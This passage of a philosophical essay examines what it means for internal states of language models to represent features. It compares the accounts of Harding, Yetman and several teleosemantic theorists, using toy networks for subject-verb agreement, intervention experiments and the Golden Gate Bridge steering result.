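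Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity is partly a matter of convenience for researchers. They cite weak evidence against uniformity from Marks and Tegmark, who found different truth directions for affirmative and negative statements about cities. A model with several such directions might still track truth, but its beliefs would be harder to find and monitor.

### Does representation depend on a task, or on the possibility of error?

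Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, gives four conditions that are together sufficient for a state to represent a feature: the state carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, exploiting it enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state helps cause that behaviour. Behaviour is "robust" if small changes in circumstances do not disrupt it. These conditions resemble Harding's, but Yetman objects to two parts of her account.

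The first objection is that Harding ties representation to a single task. A map of Toronto helps explain how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and also how she gets between any other two parts of the city. If we said only that she represents the city for the purpose of the first journey, we would lose this more general explanation.

This is a good reason to test a state on several tasks, but the results still depend on the tasks. Yetman discusses an earlier finding that BERT sometimes judges that one sentence follows from another merely because every word of the first also appears in the second. By this rule, "The cat chased the dog" follows from "The dog chased the cat". The rule works on some collections of sentences and fails on others, so whether BERT's behaviour is robust depends on which collection we choose. Yetman accepts this dependence on context and regards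 it as normal in explanation. Harding could define a broad task that includes many kinds of sentence, and the two accounts would then differ less than they first appear to.

Yetman also objects to the misrepresentation criterion. A driver who holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably fail, while a map that is correct only about highways will reliably work for someone who drives only on highways. Accuracy and error therefore do not explain success and failure by themselves, and Yetman concludes that representation need not require the possibility of error.

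The examples are a bigger problem for Harding's test than for her criterion. The highway map misrepresents the side streets, so it meets the criterion, but correcting it would not help a driver who never uses them. Correcting a map could even hurt a driver who holds it upside down. A correcting edit therefore detects an error only if the error matters to the task and the rest of the system uses the information in the normal way. Harding allows for some of this by saying that misrepresentation typically, but not always, harms performance.

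Dropping the criterion also leaves error unexplained. Yetman's four conditions could show that BERT has a state related to parts of speech, but they do not explain what it would mean for that state to be wrong about "waltzes". Yetman deliberately leaves open what determines the content of a language model's states.

### A causal role is not yet a function

Interpretability researchers often describe an edit as changing "the plural feature". *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that "feature" can mean either the vehicle inside a model or the content it carries. An experimenter who changes some numbers in an activation has changed a vehicle, but that doesn't settle whether its content was "plural".

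Even unlimited experiments might not settle what a state represents. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine neuroscientists who could record and alter any activity in a brain, and ask what else they would need to do to explain thought. Researchers already have this kind of access to neural networks, limited only by computing power. They can find out in great detail what a state does, but a consumer-based theorist also wants to know what the state is for.

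Something can play a causal role without having been selected for it. If an experimenter muffled the noise of a heartbeat, a doctor with a stethoscope might make a wrong diagnosis, so the noise plays a causal role in the diagnosis. But selection preserved hearts because they pump blood, not because they inform doctors. Similarly, if a network trained only on past-tense sentences happens to respond to tense, that response may affect its output even though training did not select for it.

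Harding's use criterion partly closes this gap by requiring the information to help with a task, not merely to affect the output. But the experimenter chooses the task, and that choice can decide whether a state is in error. Take the model that repeats the myth that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, as 70% of its training text does. Suppose a correcting edit moves some state towards "not visible from the Moon", and this lowers the probability of "Moon" from 0.7 to 0.1 and raises that of "air" from 0.3 to 0.9.

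| Measure of a good output | Before the edit | After the edit | Did the state misrepresent the wall? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the true answer | 0.3 | 0.9 | Yes |
| Average loss in predicting the text | 0.88 bits | 2.37 bits | Not by this test |

Repeating the edit would not show which measure to use. Harding stipulates the task so that researchers can test claims about representation without first settling whether a model's states have meaning independently of human interpretation. A consumer-based theorist, however, has to justify the choice of task, for example by appealing to how the model was trained or what people use it for.

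### The subject's number or the nearest noun's?

Landau and Keren hold that any serious theory of representation must explain how a state can have one determinate content when it correlates with many things. This is especially hard to explain when properties always occur together.

Suppose a small network stores a number n, which is +1 or −1, and writes "are" instead of "is" with probability σ(4n). A researcher tests it only on phrases such as "The boy near the car" and "The boys near the cars", where the subject and the noun nearest to the verb are either both singular or both plural. The labels for the two properties are identical, so a probe trained for one is also a probe for the other, and any edit that removes or corrects one does the same to the other. These tests therefore give no reason to prefer "the subject is plural" over "the nearest noun is plural" as an account of what n represents.

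To tell them apart, the researcher needs phrases in which the two nouns differ in number. The table gives the probability of "are" in two versions of the network. In one, n varies with the number of the subject, and in the other it varies with the number of the nearest noun.

| Phrase | Correct verb | n follows the subject | n follows the nearest noun |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car | is | 0.02 | 0.02 |
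| The boys near the cars | are | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| The boy near the cars | is | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| The boys near the car | are | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Flipping n reverses the preferred verb for all four phrases in both versions, because the downstream system is the same. The versions differ only in what sets n, which the researcher can discover by changing one noun at a time and watching n, but not by editing n and watching the verb.

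Harding's phrase "The man with the children" is of the useful kind, because its nouns differ in number. She also recommends running interventions on inputs that have one correlated property without the other. But each choice of inputs excludes only some alternatives. In all four phrases above, the subject is also the first noun, so a researcher would need a phrase like "Near the cars, the boy" to separate those properties. "The children" separates being plural from ending in "s", and "The scissors" separates being grammatically plural from referring to more than one object.

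In correct English, a plural subject in the present tense nearly always takes a plural verb, so a state that means "the subject is plural" is hard to distinguish from one that means "write a plural verb", whatever phrases the researcher chooses. A second task, such as choosing a pronoun, can help. After "The boys near the car blamed", a model might write "themselves", even though the past-tense verb does not show number. If flipping the state turns "are" into "is" but does not make "himself" more likely than "themselves", the state probably concerns only the verb. If flipping it changes both, "the subject is plural" is the better interpretation. Papineau's reply about the kimus relied on a similar idea, that each additional use of a state limits what it can mean.

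Herrmann and Levinstein face a harder version of this problem. Researchers need to label their data with statements whose truth is well established, and among these, the true ones are also the ones that scientists accept and that people can easily verify online. One way to separate these properties is to check whether the model's probabilities are coherent. We don't know whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but it either does or doesn't. If a model's state stands for truth, the probabilities decoded for the statement and its negation should add up to about 1. If the state stands for acceptance by scientists, both should be low, since scientists accept neither.

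Researchers may know what a state follows and still disagree about what it means. The second version of the network continues "The boy near the cars" with "are". One explanation is that n correctly represents the nearest noun and the network uses a bad rule for choosing verbs. Another is that n misrepresents the number of the subject. Setting n to the subject's true number would correct the output, but we would expect that under either explanation.

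Strictly speaking, Harding's conditions rule out an ideal edit here. The network carries information about both nouns only in n, so no edit can change the information about one noun while preserving the information about the other. Harding accepts that when properties are correlated in the training data, it may sometimes be indeterminate which of them the activations represent, much as some philosophers hold that the content of the frog's visual state is indeterminate.

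### Effects that only an edit produces

A state that the network would never enter by itself can also have a large effect on the output. In an experiment that Yetman discusses, Templeton and colleagues (2024) used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in the language model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they fixed the feature at ten times its original value, the model's output mentioned the bridge where it normally would not, and even identified the model as the bridge. Yetman thinks that this and similar features appear to meet all four conditions for representation.

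The result shows what later layers do with an extremely high value, which may differ from what they do with an ordinary one. Imagine that a feature x lies between 0 and 1 on all normal text, and that the downstream system adds

max(0, x − 5)

to the log-odds of mentioning the bridge. Within the normal range this is always zero, so x has no effect. Setting x to 10 adds 5 to the log-odds, which would raise a probability of 1% to 60%. The edit steers the output very effectively through a response that the network never normally makes.

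Claude may well use its bridge feature in the ordinary way. A better test would be to set the feature to zero on text about the bridge, where it is naturally active, and see whether the model gets worse at continuing that text.

Geiger and colleagues note that interchange interventions set part of a network only to values it takes when run on actual inputs. This rules out settings such as x = 10, but a value that is normal by itself can still form an unfamiliar combination with the rest of the activation. Swaps along a misleading direction can work this way, by activating an otherwise idle part of the network.

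On a consumer-based theory, an effect that the network never produced during training does not help determine what a state represents, because it cannot have contributed to any past success.

### What further evidence would each theorist accept?

We can compare the theories using the network that follows the nearest noun. Suppose it was trained on correct English in which the subject and the nearest noun agreed in number 90% of the time. The last column gives the content each approach would most naturally assign to n.

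| Approach | What its defender would want to know | Likely content of n |
|---|---|---|
| Millikan | Why did choosing verbs by n succeed during training? | The subject is plural |
| Papineau | What is the immediate job of each mechanism that uses n? | The subject is plural |
| Neander | Which feature of the input was n selected for responding to? | The nearest noun is plural |
| Shea | Which correlation best explains how the network performs its task? | The subject is plural |
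| Deployment functions | What do people use the network to do? | Depends on the use |

For Millikan, the best evidence would come from the network's training. Researchers could save copies of the network at different stages and find out which examples strengthened the connection from n to the verb. They could also retrain it on text in which the number of the nearest noun is unrelated to that of the subject. If n then loses its influence on the verb, it was probably useful only because it usually matched the subject's number. The saved copies give more direct evidence about the network's actual history, because retraining shows what a different history would have favoured.

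Real training text complicates Millikan's answer because people sometimes write "The key to the cabinets are". Training rewards the network for predicting what was written, including mistakes, so n might instead mean that a plural verb comes next. Researchers could check whether n also responds to other signs that a writer is about to make this mistake.

A defender of Papineau would look for other mechanisms that use n, such as one that chooses between "himself" and "themselves". A defender of Shea could ask which correlation, if it were stronger, would most improve the network's performance. The correlation between n and the nearest noun is already perfect. If n matched the subject perfectly instead, the average probability of the correct verb would rise from 0.89 to 0.98. This supports the reading "the subject is plural", although a defender of the other reading could reply that it misdescribes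 how the network chooses its verbs.

Neander's defender would vary the input one feature at a time to find what causes n, then ask whether training favoured the network for responding to that feature. n responds only to the nearest noun, so on this view "The boy near the cars" does not make n false. Millikan's defender could accept all these results and still say that n is false. They disagree about which part of the causal chain fixes content, and another edit to the network would not resolve that.

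Other theorists would look for different evidence. Williams and colleagues mention theories on which a set of states represents a domain if the relations among the states match the relations among the things in the domain. A single number with two values has too little structure to support such a claim, because it could be matched with any pair of alternatives. Yetman describes a more promising case, involving colours. Patel and Pavlick (2022) gave a GPT model 60 examples that paired numerical colour codes with names, then tested it on a different part of the spectrum. The right name was among its three most probable answers 34% of the time, compared with 13% when they had paired codes and names at random. When they changed all the pairings but preserved the relations between the colours, the figure was 36%.

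The model had therefore learned something about how colours relate to each other, rather than just memorising the pairs. A defender of the structural theory would still want to find a matching arrangement among the model's activations. Researchers could then move an activation from one colour's position to another's and check whether the model's answer changes to the name that the arrangement predicts.
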